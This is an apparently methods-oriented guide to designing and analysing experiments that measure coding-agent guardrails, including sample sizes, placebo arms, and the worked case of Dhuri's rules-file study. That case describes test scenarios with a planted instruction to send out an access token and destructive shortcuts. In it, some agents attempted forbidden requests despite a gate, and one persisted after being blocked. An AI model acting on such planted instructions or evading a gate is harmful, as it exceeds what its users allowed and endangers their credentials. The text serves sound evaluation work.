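Experimenters usually give both arms the same total budget of time, tokens and attempts. Otherwise, if a verifier rejects a patch and the harness grants another attempt, the guarded arm gets more chances to succeed, and a plain retry without the verifier might have worked as well. With a fixed total, time spent waiting for a test suite comes out of the agent's working time, as it would in a real job with a deadline.

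Every run should also start from the same saved state, including any memory the agent carries between tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that this memory may already contain the answer to a test task. If it does, freezing the memory doesn't help, because the answer is still in it.

### Assigning the arms and checking the assignment

If the tasks can be reset, the simplest design runs every task in every arm, in random order. Randomizing the order keeps changes during the experiment, such as a busy server or an unannounced model update, from systematically favoring one arm. If a task can be run only once, a random number generator should assign it to an arm, since an engineer choosing by hand may well send the worrying tasks to the sandbox.

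The next step is to confirm that each arm received its planned treatment. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends recording, for every task, whether the agent used the component under test, whether the control arm could reach it by another route, and whether both arms had the same information about the task. Recording that the component was "enabled" isn't enough. For example, an agent in the arm without a type checker may find one installed on the machine and run it, which would make the guardrail look less useful than it is. Timing can also matter, since advice that arrives after an edit can't have influenced that edit. *Before the First Edit* (2026) examines when guidance reaches a coding agent.

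Runs in which the guardrail never triggered are still counted in the guarded arm, because grouping runs by what the agent did would bring back selection effects.

### Blind scoring and registration

Someone other than the scorer can replace the arm labels with random codes, shuffle the runs and delete any mention of the guardrail, so that the scorer's expectations don't affect the scores. The agent often can't be blinded, because it can infer from a blocked command that a gate exists.

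Registering an analysis means depositing a dated copy of it in a public archive before the first run that counts. The copy should include the hypotheses, the outcome to be measured, the rules for excluding runs, when the experiment will stop and, ideally, the code that will compute the result. A team that doesn't register its analysis can try several reasonable ones and report the one that favours its guardrail, perhaps without noticing.

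Registration still allows a second look at the data. In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) treated unplanned findings from an earlier stage as new hypotheses, registered them, and tested them on freshly generated programs. The new programs guarded against findings that came from chance variation in the earlier ones, but the tasks were the same, so the test couldn't show that the findings would hold on other tasks.

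### Paired runs on fixed tasks

A paired ablation runs each task with and without the guardrail. Tasks differ greatly in difficulty, and pairing removes most of that variation from the comparison because each task counts equally in both arms. This design is the best default when the agent works on files that the experimenter can copy and restore. It is a poor fit for live work, where there is no reason to fix the same bug twice, and its results cover only the tasks in the set.

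An experimenter can study only tasks that the agent has already failed. The comparison stays fair as long as the tasks are selected before the experimental conditions start to differ. In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, Aphale and Singh (2026) collected 252 programs that had failed to make a simulated robot arm lift or stack a cube, then gave every method the same failures to recover from. The results describe recovery after a failure, so they can't show whether a method would have prevented it.

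### Testing several guardrails together

Most harnesses have more than one guardrail, and two that work well separately may catch the same failures. A factorial design tests every combination. Suppose a team runs the same tasks in four arms and gets these failure rates.

| | No gate | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| No sandbox | 10% | 6% |
| Sandbox | 6% | 5% |

Each guardrail cuts failures by 4 percentage points when it is the only one. If their effects simply added up, the two together would leave a rate of 2%. The actual rate is 5%, and the gap is called the interaction:

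interaction = 5 − 6 − 6 + 10 = +3 points

If the team had started with both guardrails and tried removing each one separately, either change would have raised failures by only 1 point. The team might then have concluded that neither was worth keeping and dropped both, which would have doubled the failure rate. A factorial design prevents this mistake. It also uses every run to estimate the effects of both guardrails, because half of all runs have the gate and half have the sandbox.

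Guardrails and other features can interfere with one another as well as overlap. In an experiment that Baltes and Treude cite, an agent solved more hard tasks when the researchers changed only its memory than when they also made three other sets of changes.

In a full design, which tests every combination of components, the number of arms doubles with each added component. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) describes a full design for an agent that translates mathematics into Lean, a proof-checking language. The researchers switched compiler feedback, search tools and a specialised translation model on and off in all eight combinations. Five components would need 32 arms, but Baltes and Treude plan to test five, including a permission gate, in only 16.

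One standard way to choose the 16 is to keep the combinations with none, two or four components switched on. Each component is then on in half the arms, and each pair is on together in a quarter of them, just as in the full design. However, the experimenter can't separate the joint effect of any pair from the joint effect of the other three components, and has to assume that such three-way effects are negligible. That assumption is often reasonable, but a team that suspects three of its guardrails of blocking one another should test all the combinations of those three.

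### Placebo arms

A guardrail usually adds more than the part that is supposed to work. A rules file adds text to the model's input, and a checker adds time, messages and another attempt. A placebo arm includes these extras but leaves out the part that is supposed to work. For a rules file, the placebo can be a neutral file of the same length. For a checker, it can be a request to revise the code that leaves out the checker's findings. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) uses such a request, with only a note that the model's earlier program may or may not pass. In the other arm, the model also receives the verdict and the score.

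İşcan shows how much the choice of control can matter. The experiment used three very small code models and 290 cases where eight earlier programs had all failed the visible tests. Each arm then got the same number of new attempts. A case counted as solved if a new program passed both the visible tests and a hidden set.

| What the model received before a new attempt | Cases solved, of 290 |
|---|---|
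| Its failed program | 8 |
| Its failed program and generic bullet points | 11 |
| Its failed program and the actual test findings | 26 |
| Nothing from the earlier attempt | 26 |

The findings clearly beat the generic bullet points, so their content helped. But starting again from scratch solved just as many cases. Showing a model its own failed program seems to have lowered its success rate, and the findings then made up the loss. A team that compared only the first and third rows would have concluded that test findings triple the success rate, and might have built a feedback system that was no better than a fresh attempt. In a small separate sample, however, the generic bullet points beat the findings, and much larger models may use findings better.

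Aphale and Singh found a different pattern with a somewhat larger model. A program sorted each failure into one of 14 types and returned a fixed piece of advice for that type, such as an instruction to lift the object after grasping it. The model recovered from 85.3% of failures within five retries with this advice, compared with 68.3% without any. But advice for a different type of failure worked as well, at 86.1%, and so did one fixed piece of advice for each task.

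The 95% interval for the difference between matched and mismatched advice runs from 6.3 points worse to 4.8 points better with matched advice, so a modest benefit from matching remains possible. Still, general guidance about the task seems to have helped the model more than a diagnosis of its mistake. In a separate test on 700 scenes, a fixed prompt with this guidance raised first-attempt success from 19.3% to 36.9%, although the prompt also reworded the request. If most of a checker's benefit comes from such advice, a team could put it in the agent's instructions and avoid the retries.

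None of these experiments tested enforcement, since the model could ignore what it read. A checker in a harness both rejects bad code and returns a message explaining why. To separate these effects, a team could add an arm in which the checker rejects the same code but gives no reason. If that arm does as well as the one with full messages, the benefit comes from the rejection.

### Experiments in live use

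A team has to randomise real work to measure how a guardrail affects people who get used to it, switch it off or start trusting the agent more, because fixed tasks can't show these effects. The main choice is what to randomise.

| Unit | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Tasks share no files, services or memory | People may hold back tasks they don't want in one arm |
| Repository | The guardrail is part of the repository's settings | One huge repository can dominate an arm |
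| Team | The guardrail changes how people work | There are usually few teams, so the arms may differ by chance |
| Time period | Everyone uses the same service | Effects carry over into the next period |

The last three are cluster designs, in which a whole group of tasks gets the same treatment. If there are only a few teams, it helps to match similar ones in pairs and toss a coin within each pair. With time periods, tossing a coin each morning is better than alternating days, because work often follows a weekly pattern. A file deleted on a day without the gate may not cause a failure until the next day, when the gate is on. Longer periods reduce this problem. Leaving out the first hours after each switch also helps, if the plan set that rule in advance.

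Tasks within a cluster don't count as separate random assignments. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026) reports 16 independent assignments for its 320 requests to a model, because the requests belong to 16 blocks with one random bit each. Likewise, the analysis has to treat eight teams that complete 5,000 tasks as eight assignments.

### Agents that affect one another

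Randomising single tasks fails when agents share an environment. Suppose ten agents use one test database, and each has a 5% chance per day of deleting a table they all need. If any agent deletes it, all ten fail that day. A gate would stop an agent from deleting the table, and an experimenter gives it to five of the ten.

The five unguarded agents have a 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23% chance of at least one deletion in a day. A deletion makes the guarded agents fail too, so both arms show a 23% failure rate and the gate appears useless. The rate would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40% with no gates and zero with gates on all ten agents. The experiment misses this benefit because a deletion by an unguarded agent harms both arms, and gating five of the agents lowers the risk for both.

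Statisticians call it interference when the treatment in one arm affects results in the other, and it can make a guardrail look more effective than it is. For example, if a verifier runs long test suites on a server that both arms use, it may slow the unguarded agents until they run out of time, and their extra failures will look like evidence that the verifier works.

The cleanest solution is to give each run its own copy of everything it can change, including databases, caches and memory. If that isn't possible, or if the team wants to study the sharing too, it should randomize whole environments. In the example, the team would set up several databases with ten agents each and randomly choose which groups get the gate. The comparison would then be between 40% and zero, the same difference the team would see if it adopted the gate for everyone.

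### People who avoid one of the arms

People who use agents may care which arm of an experiment they are assigned to, and this can affect which tasks they submit. In METR's trial of AI coding tools, developers listed tasks from their own projects, and random assignment decided whether they could use AI on each one. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Some developers refused to join, and between 30% and 50% of the developers surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without.

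Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they had to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. This is worse than holding tasks back, because a task abandoned after assignment is missing from only one arm, which can bias the comparison. Holding a task back removes it from both arms, so the comparison stays fair but covers a narrower set of work.

In an invented example, 20% of tasks take 20 hours without AI and 10 hours with it, and the rest take 2 hours either way. The true averages are 5.6 hours without AI and 3.6 with it. If developers abandon every long task in the arm without AI, that arm's average falls to 2 hours, so AI appears to slow people down. METR judged that unfinished tasks were a less severe problem in its own data than withheld tasks.

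Engineers may refuse to run a risky job without a sandbox, or take an urgent one out of the trial because a strict gate would slow it down. The experimenter should record every task before it is assigned and report how many tasks were dropped from each arm. The experimenter should also collect outcomes for tasks where someone broke the trial's rules, and keep those tasks in the arm they were assigned to.

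METR listed several possible redesigns. Higher pay and shorter, more intensive experiments might persuade more people to comply. Assigning each developer to one arm for all tasks would reduce the incentive to hold back particular tasks. But more people might refuse to take part, and the experiment would need more developers to detect the same effect. Another option is to give everyone a fixed task.

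METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of that last idea, changed so that nobody had to work without AI. Participants were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and spent up to eight hours making a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others had achieved in eight. The pilot can't show how either model compares with no AI. A team whose engineers won't work without a gate could compare a new gate with the current one, and it may have to choose between those two anyway.

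### A worked case: Dhuri's rules-file experiment

Dhuri followed most of this procedure but made one serious mistake. The study tested whether a rules file controls a coding agent or merely advises it, using an enforced gate as the reference. The agents were Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. The three arms were no file, the 278-word rules file, and a 280-word neutral file with no checkable rules. Dhuri switched off each product's built-in permission prompts so that they wouldn't mask the effect of the file.

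The main part used 20 small repositories, each with a three-step task and hidden tests that Dhuri had written before any run. Claude Code worked on all 20, and the comparisons for the other agents used 12. The day before the run, Dhuri deposited nine hypotheses, the analysis code and the rules for reaching a verdict, including one that required at least 20 observations.

Two of these precautions changed what the study could claim. Dhuri read all 31 possible bugs flagged by automatic checkers, without knowing which arm they came from, and found that every one was a false alarm. The checkers had flagged 11 in the arm with no file, 6 with the rules file and 14 with the neutral file, so without this review the rules would have appeared to reduce bugs. The study also tested whether agents followed the rules less well as a task went on. The plan had named a method of calculating the 95% interval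 that treats each repository as a single unit. This method gave an increase of between −0.08 and 4.96 flagged bugs per 100 lines, which includes zero, so the verdict was "inconclusive". Another method gave an interval entirely above zero, from 0.11 to 4.93.

The hidden tests gave the clearest result. The table has the average share that passed at the end of each task.

| Agent | No file | Rules file | Neutral file |
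|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 98.5% | 97.2% | 95.0% |
| Codex CLI | 99.0% | 67.7% | 100.0% |
| Gemini CLI | 96.0% | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| OpenCode | 99.1% | 96.7% | 97.9% |

Only Codex CLI did much worse with the rules file, and the drop occurred in 6 of the 12 repositories. It passed everything with the neutral file, which served as a placebo, so the drop must have come from the content of the rules and not from the presence of a file. Each combination of agent, repository and arm ran only once, so nobody knows how often Codex CLI would interpret the rules this way again. Codex CLI didn't use the planned model, but it used the same one in all three arms, so the comparison holds for that model.

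In a second part, three of the agents faced temptations to break a rule. A web service refused a request while a forbidden alternative was available, a destructive command offered a shortcut, or a planted instruction told the agent to send its access token somewhere. A fourth temptation, to install an invented software package, involved no web requests and no gate. For the other three, Dhuri planned to run the no-file and rules-file arms both with and without the gate, and the neutral-file arm only without it, but the run script did not follow this plan.

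| | Without the gate | Behind the gate |
|---|---|---|
| No file | Planned, never ran | 45 runs |
| Rules file | Planned, never ran | 45 runs |
| Neutral file | 45 runs | Not planned |

Agents attempted a forbidden request in 5 of the 90 gated runs, three with no file and two with the rules file. All five were OpenCode runs. The gate blocked every attempt, so no forbidden requests got through in either arm, whatever effect the file may have had. The neutral-file runs can't show that effect either, because they differed in both the file and the gate, and they took place later, although the plan called for a random order.

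Counting attempts instead of successes doesn't make the comparison fair, because the gate can also affect how often an agent tries. A blocked agent received a reply that named the gate, and it could then give up or keep trying, as one did with seven requests. In one repository, the gate also removed the planted instruction from the service's reply, so the agents in the six gated runs there never saw it.

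Dhuri wrote the script on October 21, 2026, and noted on three successive days that it matched the plan, without rereading the part about the gate. The runs ended on October 25. Dhuri found the error on November 12 while reading the gate's logs. The missing measurement has to wait for another study.

A check of the assignments would have caught the mistake in minutes. Every run behind the gate left a gate log in its record. After a short trial of each planned combination, counting the records by file and gate and comparing the counts with the plan would have shown that two cells were empty. The check has to use the records because the experiment script's author had already reviewed the script and thought it was right.

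A stronger check is to send one forbidden request through every planned combination before the real runs begin. The request should reach the service unless the gate is in place to block it. In Dhuri's setup, the request from the arm with no file would have been rejected, even though that arm was supposed to have no gate. Running the scoring code on these trial records would also have shown that the code never counted the gate's blocks, because it would have reported none where the experimenter knew there was one.

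## Choosing the number of runs and analysing the results

Dhuri's trial was inconclusive on all four of its temptations because each arm contained only 15 runs. A team can calculate how many runs it needs before an experiment. To do this, it needs a guess at the failure rate without the guardrail, the smallest improvement worth detecting, and the two risks of error it will accept. By convention, a guardrail that does nothing should have a 5% chance of producing a statistically significant result (the significance level), and one that achieves the chosen improvement should have an 80% chance of producing one (the power).

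### Independent runs

If every run in both arms is independent, the number of runs per arm is

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the guardrail. The z values come from the normal distribution and are 1.96 for 5% significance and 0.84 for 80% power, so the first factor is about 7.85. The term in square brackets is the chance variation of one run from each arm.

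To detect a fall in the failure rate from 5% to 2.5%, a team needs 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0244) / 0.025², or about 900 runs per arm. A slightly different formula in *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample sizes for medical researchers, gives 906. The required number of runs grows quickly as failures become rarer.

| Failure rate without guardrail | With guardrail | Runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | about 200 |
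| 5% | 2.5% | about 900 |
| 1% | 0.5% | about 4,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | about 47,000 |

An experiment with too few runs can exaggerate the effect when it finds a significant one. With 200 runs per arm, a difference must be about 3.7 percentage points or more to be significant. If the true reduction is 2.5 points, any significant reduction will overstate it by about 50% or more. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites earlier research on language models that found the same kind of exaggeration.

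### Running both arms on the same tasks

By the same formula, detecting a rise in task success from 80% to 84% takes about 1,440 runs per arm. Pairing can cut this by two thirds. If both arms attempt the same tasks, the tasks that both complete or both fail reveal nothing about which arm is better, so the calculation depends on the share of tasks where they disagree, d, and the difference in success rates, δ:

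n = [z_α/2 × √d + z_β × √(d − δ²)]² / δ²

If the agent solves 7% of tasks only with the guardrail and 3% only without it, the team needs about 490 pairs of runs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to statistics for language-model tests, gives a general formula that yields 483.

Pairing helps because tasks that are hard in both arms cancel out of the comparison. In statistical terms,

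Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

and the last term grows as the arms agree more about which tasks are hard. In the example, pairing reduces the variance from 0.294 to 0.098. If the outcomes in the two arms were unrelated, they would disagree on 29.6% of tasks, and pairing would save nothing.

A disagreement rate of 10% may be optimistic, because an agent often disagrees with itself. For two runs of an unchanged agent with success rate p, the expected disagreement is

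d = 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)

where ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks rather than from the agent's inconsistency. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran most of their agents 64 times on each question. They found values of ρ from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts. With ρ at 0.5 and a success rate of 80%, an agent disagrees with itself on 16% of tasks. At that rate, the team would need about 780 pairs. A small pilot that runs the unguarded arm twice can estimate the disagreement before the team settles on a number.

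### Repeating a task

Running a task five times gives less information than running five different tasks. The design effect measures the loss. If a team runs each task m times,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

and dividing the total number of runs by this figure gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative. With ρ = 0.5, five runs on each of 100 tasks have a design effect of 3, so the 500 runs are worth about 167. Ten runs per task would raise this only to 182, and no number of repeats could take it past 200.

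Mustahsan and colleagues give an error formula that treats all repeats as independent, which Miller warns against. In this example, it would make the margin of error too small by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. Such mistakes seem to be common. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study by Messing found that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

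For a fixed number of runs, new tasks are at least as informative as repeats, but a team may have only 100 suitable tasks. Repeats are more useful in a paired comparison than the figure of 167 suggests, because pairing removes much of the variation between tasks. In a paired comparison, ρ is the correlation between repeated differences on the same task. If it is 0.2, five pairs of runs on each of the 100 tasks give as much information as 278 independent pairs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that after pairing, run-to-run noise usually exceeded the noise from the choice of tasks. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest difference that a single unpaired comparison could establish was about 11 points. Either pairing or averaging over repeats reduced this to 8 points, and doing both reduced it to between 2 and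 4.

In Miller's example with 198 questions, asking each question ten times instead of once cuts the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The formula is correct, but the example uses a variance between questions of 1/9, when its assumptions imply 1/12. The corrected figures are 12.9 and 6.8 points.

### Tasks from the same source

Different tasks can also resemble one another because they come from the same repository or template. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested how well the design effect predicts the loss of precision this causes. Among variants of school mathematics problems built from templates, ρ was 0.74. When 100 problems came from ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 51% of the time.

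Repositories matter less. The ρ within a repository was typically about 0.04 in SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 coding problems whose hidden tests OpenAI audited. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories were only as informative as 26 chosen at random. The simple formula underestimated the growth in spread by 13% to 21% for the templates and overestimated it for small numbers of repositories. A version that accounted for the limited supply of templates and repositories was usually within a few percent, though its prediction was about 7% too high when all 40 tasks came from one repository. For single-attempt success rates, Qiu also widened the ordinary intervals by a factor of the square root of the design effect, with ρ estimated from other results. The widened intervals contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time, even with a single repository.

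The number of runs needed also depends on whether the team wants to measure performance on these particular tasks or on similar tasks in general. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several agents ten times each through the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Each agent's best and worst scores differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 points, although nothing in the set-up had changed. They calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine full passes per agent, or 4,500 runs, and that a 1-point improvement takes 36 passes. These figures account only for run-to-run noise on the same 500 tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar questions in general, which needs wider intervals. A team that wants to know how a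 guardrail will perform on future work needs these wider intervals.

### When nothing fails

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a one-sided 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of 15 runs fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 18%. In Dhuri's trial, no agent installed the invented package in 15 runs without a file or in 15 runs with the rules file, but the true rate in either condition could have been well above zero. If agents installed the package 10% of the time, 15 runs would still have a 21% chance of showing no failures. Getting the bound below 1% takes 299 runs without a failure, and getting it below 0.1% takes 2,995.

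The 15 runs also came from three agents on the same five repositories, so they were not fully independent. In the extreme case where all three agents always behaved alike in a given repository, the runs would amount to five observations, and the bound would be 45%.

The usual margin of error, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), shrinks to zero when there are no failures, even though the true failure rate may still be above zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that these intervals are also too narrow in small samples with some failures. In its simulations with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, either of which takes one line of code. For 0 failures in 15 runs, the Wilson interval extends to 20%.

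### Reporting an interval

A confidence interval shows how much a guardrail might help, which a p-value does not. If an experiment has 45 failures in 900 runs without a gate and 27 in 900 with it, the p-value is 0.03 and the 95% interval for the reduction in the failure rate runs from 0.2 to 3.8 percentage points. The gate may prevent most failures or hardly any, and a team needs to know that range to decide whether the gate is worth the slower work.

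For paired runs, the interval should come from the differences on each task. If 34 of 490 tasks succeed only with a type checker and 15 succeed only without it, the estimated gain is 19/490, or 3.9 points, with a standard error of √((d − δ²)/n), or 1.4 points. The 95% interval is 1.1 to 6.7 points. The matching significance test is McNemar's, which uses only the tasks where the arms disagree:

χ² = (34 − 15)² / (34 + 15) = 7.4

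Here p is about 0.007. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend a version of the test that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that this correction considerably reduces power, as does the common "exact" version, and that the plain test and a variant called mid-p do better.

These calculations use one pair of runs per task. If the team repeats runs, it should first average the results for each task in each arm and then calculate the interval from each task's difference between the two averages.

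### Testing several things at once

A team that tests four guardrails against four classes of failure has the same problem that inflated the language study's results, where 16 tests carried a 56% chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. The false discovery rate procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the kth with k × 0.05/16. It treats as significant the last p-value that falls at or below its threshold and all those before it. In this invented example, 11 of the 16 p-values are above 0.05.

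| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | False discovery rate threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0031 | 0.0031 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0031 | 0.0063 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.0031 | 0.0094 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.0031 | 0.0125 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.0031 | 0.0156 |

Five results are significant without correction, four with the false discovery rate procedure, and one with Bonferroni. The false discovery rate procedure is less strict, so it suits a first screening, where the team will retest whatever looks promising. Bonferroni makes more sense if a single false alarm would have serious consequences, for example if the team would remove human review because of it. However, at Bonferroni's threshold of 0.0031, detecting a fall from 5% to 2.5% takes about 1,660 runs per arm instead of 900.

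Both corrections depend on which tests are counted, so the team has to list the tests before it sees the results. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) corrected its main tests together and labelled the rest exploratory. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects across every comparison, including those a user might prefer not to report.

Another option is to test hypotheses in a fixed order and stop at the first result that isn't significant, which limits false positives without lowering the significance threshold. Dhuri planned to compare the rules file with the neutral file only if the rules file first led to fewer bugs than having no file. It did not, so Dhuri never made the second comparison.

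### Claiming that a guardrail has no effect

Before claiming that a guardrail makes no difference, a team has to choose an equivalence margin, which is the largest difference it would ignore. If the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin on both sides of zero, the team can claim equivalence at the 5% level. With 900 runs and 45 failures in each arm, the interval extends 1.7 percentage points on either side of zero. The team can then claim that any difference is smaller than 2 points, but not that it is smaller than 1 point. The 1-point claim would take about 8,100 runs per arm.

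For benign loss, the team can use a one-sided test of whether the guardrail lowers task completion by more than a set margin. If the guardrail has no effect on completion and the arms disagree on 10% of tasks, the team needs about 1,550 pairs to rule out a loss of more than 2 percentage points. Dhuri set a margin of five points for hidden tests. The average fall was 7.7 points, but the interval was too wide to show whether the true fall exceeded five, so the verdict was "inconclusive".

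Dhuri also registered a rule that an interval of zero width would count as inconclusive. The rule applied to the main comparison of bugs, where all 56 pairs were tied at zero and the resulting zero-width interval could be mistaken for proof of perfect equivalence. By the bound for zero events, 56 ties are compatible with a difference in up to 5% of pairs, and more if the pairs are not independent.

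A team can check its whole analysis by comparing two sets of runs from the same arm. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes a null test of this kind, along with tests on known differences. If such comparisons show a significant difference much more than 5% of the time, the analysis's intervals are too narrow.

### Studying rare failures

Few teams can do 47,000 runs per arm to study a failure that occurs once in 1,000 tasks. They can instead build tasks that provoke the failure, for example by leaving a powerful access token where the agent will find it. If this raises the failure rate to 20%, about 200 runs per arm are enough to detect a halving of that rate. But such tasks don't always provoke many failures. Agents in Dhuri's trial attempted a forbidden request in only 5 of 90 gated steps, and at that rate, detecting a halving would take about 800 steps per arm.

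Weighting failures by severity makes the result more relevant but doesn't reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose a minor failure has a weight of 1 and occurs in 5% of tasks, a serious one has a weight of 10 and occurs in 0.5%, and a disaster has a weight of 1,000 and occurs in 0.01%. Disasters then account for half of the expected score per task and over 99% of its variance. An experiment with 1,000 tasks per arm has a 90% chance of seeing no disasters in a given arm, and a single one would outweigh all the other failures combined. Detecting a halving of the expected score would take about 118,000 runs per arm. Researchers would do better to report each level of severity separately and study disasters with tasks built for them.

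The failure rate on such tasks is not the everyday rate, which also depends on how often the situation arises:

everyday rate = share of tasks with the temptation × failure rate when tempted

If an exposed token appears in one in 500 everyday tasks, and a gate cuts misuse from 20% to 10% of those tasks, the everyday failure rate falls from 4 to 2 per 10,000 tasks. If the gate also blocked legitimate work in 1% of all everyday tasks, it would disrupt 100 tasks to prevent two failures. The team could not measure this tradeoff with the elicited tasks alone, because they contain no ordinary work to disrupt.

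Even the halving may not carry over to real use. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, advises evaluators to match the conditions of real use as far as practical, including the style of interaction and the complexity of tasks. Elicited tasks are designed to depart from those conditions. An agent may treat an obvious trap differently from an accidental one, and whoever builds the traps usually knows which routes the gate blocks.

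To estimate the everyday benefit, the team also has to count how often the temptation appears in a random sample of real tasks. If it appears in two of 1,000 tasks, the 95% interval for its frequency runs from about 0.02% to 0.7%. The gate might then prevent from 0.2 to 7 failures per 10,000 tasks, even if the team measured its effect on tempted agents perfectly.

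## Testing type checkers and compilers

Few experiments have tested a type checker on its own, although it should be among the simplest guardrails to test because it takes little compute and is easy to switch off. Many also change the programming language or the number of attempts, or they measure whether code compiles instead of whether it works.

### How types can affect an agent

Software can check types while a model is writing a program. The model produces the program one token at a time, and the software discards any token that would make a type error unavoidable, so the model has to choose a different one.

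More often, the harness runs a checker after an edit and returns the errors. The harness in *openJiuwen* (2026) ranks the errors, removes duplicates, and limits how many it returns in total and per file, so that a long list doesn't crowd out the task.

Types can also help an agent read existing code, even if no checker runs. If a function's first line declares that it takes a customer number and returns a list of orders, the agent may not need to read the rest of the function.

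An experiment that turns off the checker but keeps the annotations (written type declarations) measures only the effect of the error messages. Comparing a typed language with an untyped one measures that effect together with the effects of the annotations and every other difference between the languages.

### Comparing languages

Giving an agent the same task in several languages removes one weakness of the GitHub study by Ray and colleagues, in which developers had chosen their own languages. But models have seen much more code in some languages than in others, and languages also differ in their libraries and in how much code a given program needs.

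In *Which Programming Language Is Best for Claude Code?* (March 2026), Endoh asked Claude Code to build a small version of Git, the program that records changes to code. The agent wrote four commands in the first phase and added four more in the second. It completed both phases 20 times in each of 13 languages, and 20 times each in Python and Ruby with an added type checker, for a total of 600 runs, counting each phase separately. The table gives some of the results.

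| Set-up | Types checked before running | Average time | Average cost | Runs passed, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruby | No | 73 s | $0.36 | 40 |
| Python | No | 75 s | $0.38 | 40 |
| JavaScript | No | 81 s | $0.39 | 40 |
| Go | Yes | 102 s | $0.50 | 40 |
| Rust | Yes | 114 s | $0.54 | 38 |
| Python with mypy | Yes | 125 s | $0.57 | 40 |
| TypeScript | Yes | 133 s | $0.62 | 40 |
| Lua | No | 144 s | $0.58 | 40 |
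| Haskell | Yes | 174 s | $0.74 | 39 |
| Ruby with Steep | Yes | 187 s | $0.84 | 40 |

The three fastest and cheapest languages are all dynamically typed. But Perl, Lua and Scheme are also dynamically typed, and they took longer than Go, Rust and Java, so type checking can't be the whole explanation. Endoh, who helps develop Ruby and warns readers of that bias, suggests that the models' familiarity with each language also matters.

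The benchmark can't rank the languages by reliability, because only three of the 600 runs failed. Two were in Rust and one in Haskell, but if Rust and Python were equally reliable, two failures between them would both fall in Rust 25% of the time. Python passed all 40 runs, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 7%, or more if the two phases of a trial tend to fail together. A checker could eliminate a failure rate that high without the benchmark detecting any benefit.

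The agent could also run the tests and was told to make sure they passed, which removed most of the bugs the tests could find. As Endoh notes, the untyped programs may still contain type errors in code the tests never run. Measuring those errors would require a second, hidden set of tests.

In *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026) measured token use more carefully. They gave five models the same 100 programming-contest problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, with visible tests, and fitted a regression with a separate baseline for each problem. Success rates were mostly similar across languages, except that Gemma did much worse in OCaml. The table shows how many tokens three of the models produced relative to Python.

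| Model | Java | Rust | OCaml |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.85 (not significant) | 1.07 (not significant) | 1.44 |
| Qwen | 1.21 | 1.20 | 1.69 |
| GLM | 1.34 | 1.57 | 1.54 |

Across all five models, OCaml took between 1.28 and 1.69 times as many tokens as Python. Java is a useful comparison because its compiler also checks types, and models have probably seen about as much Java as Python. One large public collection of code contains around 200 GB of each, compared with 12 GB of Rust and even less OCaml. Java took fewer tokens than OCaml with all three models in the table, which suggests that much of OCaml's extra token use comes from the models' unfamiliarity with it.

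The agents' work supports this explanation. When Gemma wrote OCaml, 92% of its failed versions did not compile. In one task, it kept resubmitting identical code with the same type errors. Once it identified the mistake, its original algorithm passed every test, so the problem had been its knowledge of OCaml.

Some agents also avoided their assigned language. On one OCaml problem, Qwen spent 12 turns solving the task in Python before translating the answer. The comparison between the two languages is harder to interpret because some of the work in the OCaml arm was done in Python.

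### Switching a checker on within one language

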